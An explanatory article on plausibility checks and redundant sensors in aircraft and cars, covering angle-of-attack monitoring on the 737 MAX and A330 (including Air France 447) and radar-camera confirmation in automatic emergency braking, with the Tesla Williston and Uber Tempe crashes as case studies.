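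Placing sensors in separate locations helps against bird strikes, and a vane on each side of the nose reduces the sideslip problem that Airbus encountered in 1991. Rain and rinse water can still reach both sides. Spacing sensors further apart may require a wider comparison limit.

Measurements are least likely to fail together when they rely on different physical principles. Ice on a vane's bearing does not affect an angle of attack calculated from the aircraft's motion and airspeed. The weight comparison on XL 888T similarly revealed a fault that comparing the two frozen vanes could not. But calculating the angle from airspeed also depends on the pitot probes, which rain can affect at the same time as the vanes.

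Separate maintenance crews may still follow the same faulty instructions. When airlines replaced the conical plates on the A330 and A340 with flat ones, a mistake in Airbus's instructions led to several incorrect installations, each causing a small error in the measured angle. The original choice of plate could also have spread widely. EASA's *AD 2012-0264-E* (2012) records that the agency had required similar conical plates on the A320 family before withdrawing the requirement. Staggering the work can help more than using different people. If a mechanic replaces one sensor and the aircraft flies before anyone touches the other two, a mistake shows up as a disagreement with two sensors that are still right.

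## Testing whether a reading is physically plausible

The weight comparison that revealed the frozen vanes on XL 888T was a plausibility check, because it tested the angle-of-attack readings against a different kind of measurement rather than against each other. Unlike a comparison monitor, such a check can test each vane separately, identify the faulty one, and detect a fault that all the vanes share. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on the loss of Air France flight 447, reviewed 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. In two of them, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeed readings matched but were both wrong.

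Plausibility checks are hard to design because the designer has to decide beforehand which readings could be correct, including in emergencies that almost no aircraft has been through.

### Limits on range, rate and phase of flight

A range limit rejects values that the quantity should never take. An angle-of-attack limit of 30° would reject the 74.5° reading on Ethiopian 302, but it would accept the Lion Air vane's readings, which were 21° too high, whenever the true angle was below 9°.

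A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast. The BEA gives the example of an A330 whose pitot probes ice up at 35,000 feet, making its true airspeed appear to drop from 461 to 182 knots. If that happened within a second, the aircraft would be decelerating at about 15 g. A computer can therefore reject the reading even if all three probes ice up together and still agree. The A330's flight control computers monitor for sudden drops in several airspeeds at once. Rate limits miss slow faults. They would also have missed the Lion Air error, which was present from the start of the takeoff roll. Designers can add a persistence time, as in cars that ignore very brief radar echoes, but this also delays the response to a real danger.

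Limits can be tighter if they depend on what the aircraft is doing. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a faster aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack to carry the same weight. If a wing needs 8° at 140 knots, measured from the angle at which it produces no lift, it needs only 8 × (140/250)² = 2.5° at 250 knots with the same flap setting. A reading of 20° at 250 knots is suspicious, although it would be within a general range limit. But a 2 g manoeuvre at that speed needs about 5°, so the limit must allow for hard manoeuvres.

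### Calculating a reading from other sensors

The most informative check calculates what the sensor should read. Engineers call the result a synthetic reading. With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going:

angle of attack ≈ pitch − arcsin(vertical speed / airspeed).

Suppose the nose is 8° up and the aircraft is flying at 250 knots and climbing at 20 knots, or about 2,000 feet per minute. The flight path is then arcsin(20/250) = 4.6° above the horizon, so the angle of attack is about 8° − 4.6° = 3.4°. If the left vane reads 25° and the right vane 4°, the estimate shows that the left vane is wrong.

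The calculated angle is only approximate. A 10-knot updraft would raise the true angle by 2.3° without changing the calculated one. An airspeed reading 10% too high would add about 0.4° to the calculated angle. Such a check can easily find a 21° error, but finding a 4° error requires averaging for longer so that gusts cancel out. On Lufthansa 1829, a calculated angle would have been about 2.5° below the frozen readings during the dive. A gust could explain that gap for a few seconds but would be unlikely to last most of a minute.

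Airspeed can be checked in a similar way. In the BEA's icing example, ground speed does not depend on the pitot probes, so the aircraft's computers treat the whole apparent loss of airspeed as a change in wind.

| | Before icing | After icing |
|---|---|---|
| Ground speed | 431 knots | 431 knots |
| True airspeed from the probes | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind this implies | 30 knots, headwind | 249 knots, tailwind |

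The wind can't change by 279 knots in a moment, so the probes must be wrong. If the computer had stored the earlier wind, it could add the 30-knot headwind to the 431-knot groundspeed and keep using an airspeed of 461 knots. This estimate would become less accurate as the wind changed, but even a 50-knot change would produce a much smaller error than the iced probes did.

The stored wind value is necessary because the aircraft normally calculates the wind from its airspeed. If it kept updating the wind after the probes iced up, the synthetic airspeed would reproduce the fault. The encyclopedia article *Synthetic air data system* mentions airborne weather radar as another source of wind data. The BEA's investigators used a similar method to calculate the aircraft's Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and the result matched the recorded values well.

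### Boeing's five monitors

Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system for the 737 MAX relies mainly on expected behaviour by phase of flight. It has five monitors in the air data system, and Boeing describes three:

- As the aircraft pitches up at takeoff, each vane should swing briefly to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has gathered enough speed, each vane should return to near zero.
- After a bird strike, a vane can rotate to a very high value and its anti-ice heater can lose current.

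The third monitor is the least likely to reject a good vane, because a real stall produces a high angle but does not cut off the heater's current.

Boeing's descriptions are short, but they suggest how each monitor would respond to the faults in earlier accidents and incidents.

| Fault | Takeoff swing | Near zero at speed | Signs of a bird strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vane reads 21° high throughout (Lion Air 610) | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
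| Vane jumps to 74.5° after liftoff (Ethiopian 302) | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the heater fails too |
| Vane seized before takeoff | Catches it | Depends on the angle | Misses it |
| Vane freezes at 4° during the climb (Lufthansa 1829) | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |

A vane frozen at 4° has already passed the takeoff test and still reads near zero. The 5.5° comparison would eventually detect the difference if only one vane froze, but if both froze together, detection would depend on the two monitors Boeing does not describe.

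When a vane fails a test, the software marks its data as faulty and either stops other systems from receiving them or substitutes a default value. The default is useful because the airspeed and altitude calculations need an angle, and a typical one causes only a small error in them, unlike a faulty reading such as 74.5°.

The pilots see an AOA FAIL alert that identifies the left or right vane as faulty. The AOA DISAGREE message indicates only that the two vanes differ, so the crew has to work through a long checklist. Unlike the sensor comparison added to MCAS after the accidents, the new system also protects the displays and the stall warning. The system addresses much of what Ewbank and Sullenberger criticised.

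Some false warnings will probably still occur. On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, before the aircraft was fast enough for the near-zero test. Boeing has therefore added a switch that turns off the stick shaker, which Canada's regulator had required. One of Boeing's engineers says it is there in case "something did get past the new monitors". Pilots no longer have to pull the circuit breaker to stop a false warning, but a crew that uses the switch by mistake will silence a real one.

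### Certification and the retrofit law

The FAA certified the 737-10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026). The journalist Guy Norris reported in 2021 that Boeing expected certification in 2023.

US law makes the system compulsory on the rest of the MAX fleet. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), one year after the 737-10's certification the agency may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to a new MAX without the system or an equivalent, and after three years nobody may operate a MAX without it. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) gives the dates as October 2027 and October 2029. The law also requires a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing has to pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements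 to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a notice to airlines covering US-registered aircraft. EASA separately agreed a retrofit with Boeing in 2021.

The law calls this a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which suggests a calculated third reading like the one EASA's director had announced in 2020. Boeing describes tests on two physical vanes and a default value, but no calculated angle. One of the other two monitors might use a calculated angle. If neither does, the aircraft can recognise more bad readings than before but has no independent estimate to use when both vanes fail.

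A software problem that delayed the 737-10's certification in autumn 2026 was in the flight management computer, which handles navigation, and was unrelated to this system. Johnsson (2026) explains in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* that if a pilot changed the programmed route after a missed approach, the autopilot could drop from its vertical navigation mode to a simpler one. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that the Canadian airline WestJet had encountered the problem in November 2024. The FAA decided on 2 October 2026 that it was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear.

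### Would the monitors have caught every failure?

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the older 737 NG for failed angle-of-attack sensors. One of them says the new monitors would have caught "every single one of those events". This is useful evidence because a monitor that missed known failures would need more work, and because real failures include details that engineers might leave out of a simulation.

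The strength of this result depends on the number of failures, which Boeing does not give. Suppose the records covered five million flights averaging two hours, with two sensors per aircraft, for a total of 20 million sensor hours. At KNKT's pessimistic rate of one failure per million sensor hours, they would contain about 20 failures. Even if the system caught all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of failures, at 95% confidence. Boeing's count of stick-shaker events during or just after takeoff suggests a much lower rate, about one in ten million flight hours. At that rate, the records would contain only about one such event, although they could also contain failures from later in flight.

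The search could find only failures that left a trace in the data. Two vanes that froze at the same angle in steady flight might look healthy, and a small constant error might look like normal variation. If the engineers looked for the same patterns that the monitors detect, a perfect score was close to guaranteed. The result is also weaker if they used these failures to design the monitors. Boeing does not say whether it tested the monitors on failures set aside until the design was final, which would be a better test.

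Boeing's test pilots also simulated failures in flight, and the monitors caught them. Those tests cover only faults that somebody thought of, which is how Airbus missed the two spikes on Qantas 72.

None of this shows how often the monitors would reject a good sensor. Five monitors on each of two vanes make ten tests per flight. If each test wrongly rejected a vane once in a million flights, about one flight in 100,000 would have a false rejection, or one every ten days for a fleet making 10,000 flights a day. Each false rejection would leave the crew with one fewer vane and send mechanics to look for a nonexistent fault.

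Boeing could measure this with the same records by running the monitors on all the healthy flights. If they rejected nothing in five million flights, the true rate of false rejections would very probably be below one in 1.6 million. Boeing may well have done this, but its published claim covers only the failures. Even that test couldn't show whether the monitors would accept a correct reading during a real stall, when the aircraft needs it most, because airline flights hardly ever include one.

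### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes correctly indicated the stall, but a plausibility rule repeatedly made the computers reject their readings.

The Air France 447 accident began at 35,000 feet when the pitot probes were blocked, most likely by ice crystals. The flight control computers detected the sudden drop in several airspeeds and switched to a simpler control mode. This check worked as intended, but the crew received no message explaining what had been detected. They saw only the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting and the loss of automatic stall protection. The BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases.

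In the simpler mode, the crew depended on a stall warning. Its threshold varies with Mach number, and the iced probes made the aircraft seem much slower than it was. This probably raised the threshold to about 10°, above the actual angle of attack, and cut off the first warnings after a second or less. Brief warnings are easy to dismiss as false, and the BEA found that crews in similar incidents often dismissed them.

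The co-pilot who was flying kept pulling the nose up. At about 37,500 feet the warning started again, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The angle of attack rose to about 40°, so the air no longer met the forward-facing pitot probes head-on, and all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots.

On the A330, if all three airspeed readings are below 60 knots, the computers treat all three angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the stall warning stops. A vane needs enough airflow to align itself, and a vane that isn't aligned could cause a false warning. The rule makes sense on the runway, where a working A330 normally meets such speeds. But Air France 447 fell from about 31,500 feet to the sea in roughly two and a half minutes, an average vertical speed of more than 120 knots, so its vanes probably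 had enough airflow throughout the descent.

The intermittent stall warning was worse for the pilots than no warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he reacted by pulling up, which was the wrong response but stopped the warning. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit while the warning was starting and stopping, and the BEA thought this made it harder for him to understand what was happening.

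The 60-knot rule removed information the crew needed and made the remaining information misleading. It did not cause the stall, and the crew had already failed to respond to a continuous warning. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover control by the time the captain returned. The BEA recommended that EASA require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

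One solution is to keep the warning on once it has started. A European certification rule, quoted in a forum discussion by Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to roughly where the warning began. The system could still ignore a loose vane on the runway, because no warning would have started in flight. But if a faulty vane starts the warning, a later loss of valid data will not stop it.

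### Real emergencies can look implausible

Airliners almost never reach an angle of attack of 40°, so a designer has good reason to distrust such a reading. Suppose a vane wrongly shows 40° once in a million flight hours, and an aircraft really reaches that angle once in 100 million. About 99% of 40° readings would then be false. A check that rejects them all would nearly always be right, but it would also reject the reading every time the aircraft really was at 40°.

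Whether to accept that depends on what the reading controls. At a 1% chance of danger, a miss has to be about 99 times as harmful as a false intervention to justify acting. An alarm might meet that condition, since the pilots can still decide what to do, but automatically pushing the nose down hard near the ground probably would not. So it can make sense to reject a reading for MCAS but still use it for the stall warning.

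Further evidence can also support a surprising reading. On Air France 447, all three angle-of-attack vanes showed a very high angle. Vanes can fail together, so a calculation from other instruments would have been better evidence than their agreement. For example, if the nose is 15° up and the flight path is 25° below the horizon, the angle of attack is about 40°. An inertial system can measure both angles without a pitot probe, so this estimate would have remained available below 60 knots.

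The A330 applied a single validity test to all three vanes at once. Boeing's monitors test each vane separately, so wrongly rejecting one would leave the other side's stall warning working. But a real stall raises the angle at both vanes, so if the near-zero test remained active during a hard manoeuvre at high speed, it could reject both correct readings. Boeing has not published the limits that would show whether this can happen.

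## Requiring radar and camera to agree before braking

In many cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts only if the radar and the camera agree that there is an obstacle ahead. The two sensors measure different quantities, so software can't compare them by subtracting one reading from the other, as it can with the two vanes on the 737 MAX.

### What each sensor measures

A radar measures the distance to an object by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. It measures how fast the gap is closing from the change in the echo's frequency. Both measurements are accurate and work in the dark. Radar is much worse at showing an object's shape, and many car radars measure height poorly or not at all.

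A camera shows an object's shape and which lane it is in, and software can often recognise what the object is. Distance is harder to judge, because a car 50 metres away looks only a tenth wider than the same car at 55 metres. Darkness, fog, low sun or a dirty lens can also hide an obstacle completely.

Radar false alarms are typically caused by stationary metal objects that aren't in the car's path. When a car approaches a steel bridge over the road at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the bridge returns a strong echo and the gap closes at 30 metres per second, as it would with a car stopped in the lane. Only the bridge's height distinguishes it from the stopped car, and if it is 4.5 metres above the radar, it appears just 2.6° above straight ahead from 100 metres away. At 30 metres the angle is a much clearer 8.5°, but the car is then one second from the bridge. Overhead signs cause the same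 problem, and a metal plate in the road can return an echo from almost exactly where a stopped car would be. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, cite earlier studies of heavy vehicles in which overpasses and signs set off false alerts.

With camera confirmation, the car brakes for a stationary radar echo only if the camera also shows an obstacle there. This is less drastic than having the software ignore every stationary object, including stopped cars.

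When two angle-of-attack vanes keep disagreeing, at least one is probably faulty, but a radar and a camera can disagree at every bridge while both work correctly, because there is metal ahead and the lane is clear. If AEB switched itself off for the rest of the journey after a disagreement, as MCAS does, it would rarely be available, so the software only withholds braking for that one object. Disagreement is also a poor sign of a fault, because a camera that misses a real car produces the same pattern as a bridge.

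Using different kinds of sensor helps prevent false interventions but not missed ones. Suppose a car brakes only when its radar and camera both detect a pedestrian, and that at night the radar detects 95% of pedestrians and the camera 80%. The car brakes for 76% of pedestrians if the sensors miss people independently, 80% if the camera misses everyone the radar misses, and 75% if they never miss the same person. When both must agree, sensors with different weaknesses therefore miss slightly more dangers than sensors with the same weaknesses.

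### From radar echo to brake command

Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, describe a complete system that they built on a golf cart. It decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. **Radar track.** The software keeps sufficiently strong echoes from up to 25 metres ahead and merges neighbouring echoes that move at similar speeds. It then follows each target with a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.
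2. **Persistence filter.** A target counts only after it has appeared in three consecutive radar updates, which removes most stray echoes.
3. **Camera confirmation.** The software calculates where the target should appear in the camera image and draws a box there, covering the space from the ground to a height of 2.2 metres. It confirms the target if at least 2.5% of the pixels in the box lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness.
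4. **Time-to-collision test.** The software divides the distance by the closing speed and subtracts one second. It brakes if the result is below 2.5 seconds and the target is between 3 and 25 metres away.

The persistence filter delays braking, so the vehicle travels further before it slows. If the radar updates ten times a second, the third update comes 0.2 seconds after the first. In that time, a cart at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres and a car at 110 km/h travels 6 metres.

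The box lets the camera reject a bridge 5 metres up, because the bridge is above the box, which then contains mostly empty road. A sign at bumper height beside the lane would be inside the box, and signs have many edges, so the camera might not reject it.

Most systems use a neural network for the third step, identifying the object. Akula and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary once the radar has located a target, because a car should brake for a solid obstacle whether or not the software can identify it. Their edge test needs no training data, so it avoids the problem of objects unlike any in the training set. It takes 0.121 milliseconds per box on a laptop without a graphics processor. Its weakness is smooth surfaces. In one of the paper's examples, the test rejects a corrugated metal sheet 10.7 metres away because only 0.3% of the pixels are edges. It might reject a smooth panel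 blocking the road for the same reason.

### Setting the camera's threshold

The researchers tested the camera step on 317 images of radar targets from their drives. The first author judged that 159 showed an obstacle and 158 did not. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the camera confirms, and precision is the share of its confirmations that are real obstacles. The paper gives the counts for thresholds of 0.025 and 0.080, and the other counts here follow from its published rates.

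| Edge-density threshold | Recall | Precision | Obstacles missed, of 159 | False confirmations, of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.526 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.025 (used on the cart) | 0.994 | 0.664 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.050 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 28 | 27 |
| 0.080 | 0.818 | 0.844 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.150 | 0.465 | 0.937 | 85 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.080 cuts false confirmations from 80 to 24 but increases missed obstacles from 1 to 29. Almost all of that change occurs between 0.025 and 0.050.

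At a threshold of 0.025, the camera confirms 99.4% of obstacles but also 51% of non-obstacles, so its agreement only doubles the odds that an obstacle is there, while its disagreement divides them by nearly 80. At 0.080, agreement multiplies the odds by about five, and disagreement divides them by less than five. The lower threshold makes sense if the camera is meant to veto only the most obvious radar mistakes, but camera agreement at that threshold doesn't make a doubtful radar target much more credible.

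Precision also depends on what share of the targets are real obstacles. Half of these images showed an obstacle. If only one radar target in ten were an obstacle, the same camera step would have a precision of about 18% at 0.025 and 37% at 0.080.

The same effect probably explains the paper's worst result, a precision of 0.269 in the evening, which Akula and colleagues attribute to extra edges from street lights and reflective surfaces. The published figures imply that only 14 of the 92 evening images showed an obstacle, compared with 145 of the 225 daytime images. The camera wrongly confirmed 38 of the 78 empty evening images (49%) and 42 of the 80 empty daytime images (53%), so it was no more prone to false confirmations in the evening but had fewer real obstacles to confirm.

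The recall figure covers only targets that the radar had already found. It excludes obstacles the radar missed, and this design does not use the camera to search for those. One person did all the labelling. The researchers also chose images from four bands of edge density, which is the quantity the test uses, so both error rates may differ from those in ordinary driving.

### An obstacle is not always a danger

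The researchers then tested the whole system, with a safety driver on board, at 20 to 30 km/h. It braked in all 33 staged tests with a real threat, including pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles. With 33 successes, the true miss rate could be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence), and the tests provide little evidence of how the system performs at motorway speeds.

It also braked in all three tests without a threat, in which an object stood near the cart but mostly outside its path. Three tests are very few, but braking in all of them would be unlikely if the true rate of false interventions in such situations were below about 37%.

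Akula and colleagues expect a threshold of 0.080 to reduce these false interventions substantially, but this seems doubtful because the objects were real, and real objects at close range usually have plenty of edges. A pedestrian and a motorcyclist in the paper's examples score 0.190 and 0.205, well above either threshold. The camera step checks whether an object is present, but these tests required judging whether the cart would hit it. The published braking rule judges this only by distance and closing speed. At 30 km/h even the time-to-collision test excludes very little, because the cart travels 29 metres in 3.5 seconds, farther than the system's 25-metre range. Better prediction of the cart's path would probably help more than a stricter camera check.

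The system braked in 29 of 33 drives in ordinary traffic. The researchers reviewed the recordings and found a real obstacle in the cart's path each time. Some of the braking may still have been unnecessary, since a car slowing down ahead also counts as a real obstacle. Few drivers would accept emergency braking on nearly nine drives in ten.

Gong and Wang found a similar problem on 20 London buses fitted with radar and camera. The system ran in shadow mode, so it recorded when it would have braked but did not apply the brakes. They classed 63 of 123 braking events as false, either because the predicted collision was too far off or because the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. The second criterion is weak, since a driver may steer away or be slow to react. Without it, 42 false events remain. In 38 of these, the system had a target ahead, but the calculated time to collision was above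 the limit. Most of the 42 events therefore seem to have involved a real object and a premature decision to brake.

### A crossing truck in Williston, Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the side of the truck's trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, was on. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was also on, but it did not brake the car.

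NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the US road-safety regulator's investigation report, states that the automatic emergency braking (AEB) required the radar and camera to agree before it would brake. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a narrower rule for when the cruise control was on. If the camera detected an object in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the radar had to detect it too.

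The NTSB found no record that the system had detected the truck, as either a moving or a stationary object, so the evidence doesn't establish that one sensor detected it and the other vetoed the braking. If neither sensor produced a usable detection, a rule that let either one trigger the brakes would not have helped. The records don't completely rule out a veto, though, because software might have discarded a radar echo before the car stored anything about it.

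Both sensors had limitations that could make them miss the truck. The camera's software had learned to recognise vehicles mainly from images of their rear ends, and NHTSA notes that the side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target. The radar system was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A truck crossing at a right angle barely moves towards or away from the radar, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, as it does with a stationary object such as a bridge.

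The radar and camera used different physics, but Tesla had designed both to prevent rear-end collisions, and that shared purpose acted as a common cause of failure. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed the AEB in its cars up to the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. An industry research project had concluded in 2011 that such braking was unlikely soon, partly because it would be difficult to add without causing more false activations.

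NHTSA found no defect. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip but detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of only 25 seconds, and a driver who relies on the automation this heavily is a poor backup when it misses something.

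### A one-second wait in Tempe, Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 mph approached a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's crash report, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

Uber's software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each switch made it discard its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

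The software then waited one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down towards the centre console, where she kept her phone, and looked up about a second before impact.

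The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. It slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph in that time, but only because it was already preparing for a right turn. It hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

The delay also interacted badly with Uber's limits on automatic braking, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Action suppression began only when avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than these limits allowed. If that was still true after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the crash. Another second of driving towards an obstacle usually makes a crash harder to avoid, so the car would brake hard after the delay only if the obstacle moved away or the software revised its prediction.

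Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. With about 22 metres left and Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been just over 20 mph. The car lost far more distance to the confused classifications than to the delay, travelling more than 80 metres between first detecting her and identifying the danger.

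The Volvo's own AEB, which used radar and camera, might have done better, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its AEB avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In most of the simulations, slowing the car gave the pedestrian enough time to walk clear. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which is optimistic for a dark road, but a British track test gave them some support. The same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

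The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in an experimental system expected to make errors, but criticised the lack of other protection. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and left the Volvo AEB switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result doesn't show that the car could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

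### How many crashes AEB prevents

The best recent figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), PARTS matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 US states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. In 2016, an insurance industry institute had predicted a reduction of about 40%.

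Researchers making such comparisons rarely know how far each car has been driven. They can instead estimate a car's exposure to traffic from crashes that AEB should not affect, such as being hit from behind. If false braking causes other drivers to run into cars with AEB, this method overestimates those cars' exposure and makes AEB look more effective than it is.

PARTS (2025) checked this with mileage data and found that, per mile driven, cars with AEB were hit from behind about as often as other cars, or less often. This supports the method and is some evidence that false interventions do not cause many rear-end crashes. They could still cause a small number if some other difference between the cars offsets the increase. The data also exclude braking that frightened people without causing a crash, which many drivers complain about.

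The 49% figure may understate AEB's effect when it is on, because PARTS knew which cars had the system but not whether drivers had switched it off. It also leaves out crashes that AEB made less severe. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, published in November 2025, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, with the largest reduction in the newest cars.

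In some of the remaining rear-end crashes, the system will have intervened, but too late to stop the car. Lighter cars with AEB also had fewer rear-end crashes in the PARTS crash study, about 4% fewer for each 1,000 pounds less vehicle weight.

The results are much poorer for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. AEB designed to detect pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by only 9%. They return weaker radar echoes than cars, are harder to see at night, and often step into the road with little warning, but the figure doesn't separate these causes. It also combines systems with very different capabilities, so it can't show how many of the missed interventions came from requiring two sensors to agree. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise similar cars with different confirmation rules.

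PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in August 2026, looks more closely at where the systems fall short by comparing the share of equipped vehicles in relevant crashes across different drivers, roads and weather. If AEB helps less in the dark, for example, equipped cars should make up a larger share of crashes in the dark than in daylight. The study found that performance varies with real-world conditions. Such comparisons need care, because people who drive newer cars may also drive at different times and on different roads.

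## False braking and the dispute over removing radar

A car that brakes only when radar and camera agree rarely brakes for a bridge, but it also fails to brake for anything that either sensor misses. Tesla has moved away from that rule twice, first toward radar and later toward cameras. In September 2016, four months after the fatal crash in Williston, it announced that its cars would begin braking for objects detected by radar even if the camera had not recognised them. To keep the cars from braking for bridges and signs, Tesla's fleet would log stationary radar echoes that drivers had passed safely, and other cars would then ignore those echoes.

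Tesla dropped radar from new Model 3s and Model Ys for North America in May 2021, and from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to Teslarati. Some owners of older cars found that technicians had unplugged the radar during a service visit. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in 2021 that a "pure vision solution" could make a car dramatically safer than the average person.

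Some of Tesla's engineers disagreed and asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of removing the radar, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Former employees, test drivers and safety officials told the newspaper that crashes and near misses increased after the change. They may well be right, but we can't tell from their impressions whether the cause was the loss of the radar or other changes in the software.

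### Which sensor should win?

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that all of Uber's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar. He thought this was the right solution but said he "could be proven wrong". Musk replied that radar and lidar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention", according to Teslarati. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked. He said this was why Waymo's robotaxis couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, though this doesn't settle which sensor a car should trust when they disagree.

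The question is a fair one. Suppose that on a clear day the camera detects 98% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in one harmless situation in 10,000. The radar detects 90% and gives a false alarm in one in 100. If the two err independently and a million situations include 100 real dangers, the simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Dangers missed | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2 | 100 |
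| Either sensor | 0.2 | 10,100 |
| Both sensors | 12 | 1 |

Adding the radar makes one of the two errors much worse under either rule, so a designer choosing among these three could reasonably leave it out.

But software doesn't have to choose one rule and respond the same way every time. It can treat each combination of signals differently:

| Signals | Real dangers | Harmless situations | Probability of danger |
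|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar both signal | 88 | 1 | 99% |
| Only the camera signals | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Only the radar signals | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |

The camera raises 198 alarms, each about 50% likely to be real, and the car can't tell them apart without the radar. Adding the radar lets the car brake hard for the 89 alarms that are almost certainly real and gently for the 109 that are probably false. Disagreement between the sensors is useful here even though the radar is much weaker than the camera.

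In this example, Musk is right to prefer the camera when only the radar detects a danger. At night he may be wrong. If darkness cuts the camera's detection rate to 60%, the radar-only alarms include 36 real dangers instead of 2. Braking for these alarms is then worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 280 times as harmful as a false intervention, compared with more than 5,000 times in daylight.

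A car without radar follows the camera in all conditions. This settles Musk's question of which sensor to believe when radar and camera disagree, but the car can no longer detect when radar would have contradicted the camera.

An extra sensor can add errors if the software doesn't weight its readings correctly for each situation, even though it can't make the best possible decision worse, because the software could always ignore it. If the software gives a radar echo under a bridge the same weight as one on an open road, the radar will add errors. Many car radars measure height poorly, which made this weighting difficult, and a company might get better results by putting all its effort into cameras. Musk applied this argument to both radar and lidar. It is a good argument against a particular radar, but it is much less convincing against lidar, which measures an object's shape and height.

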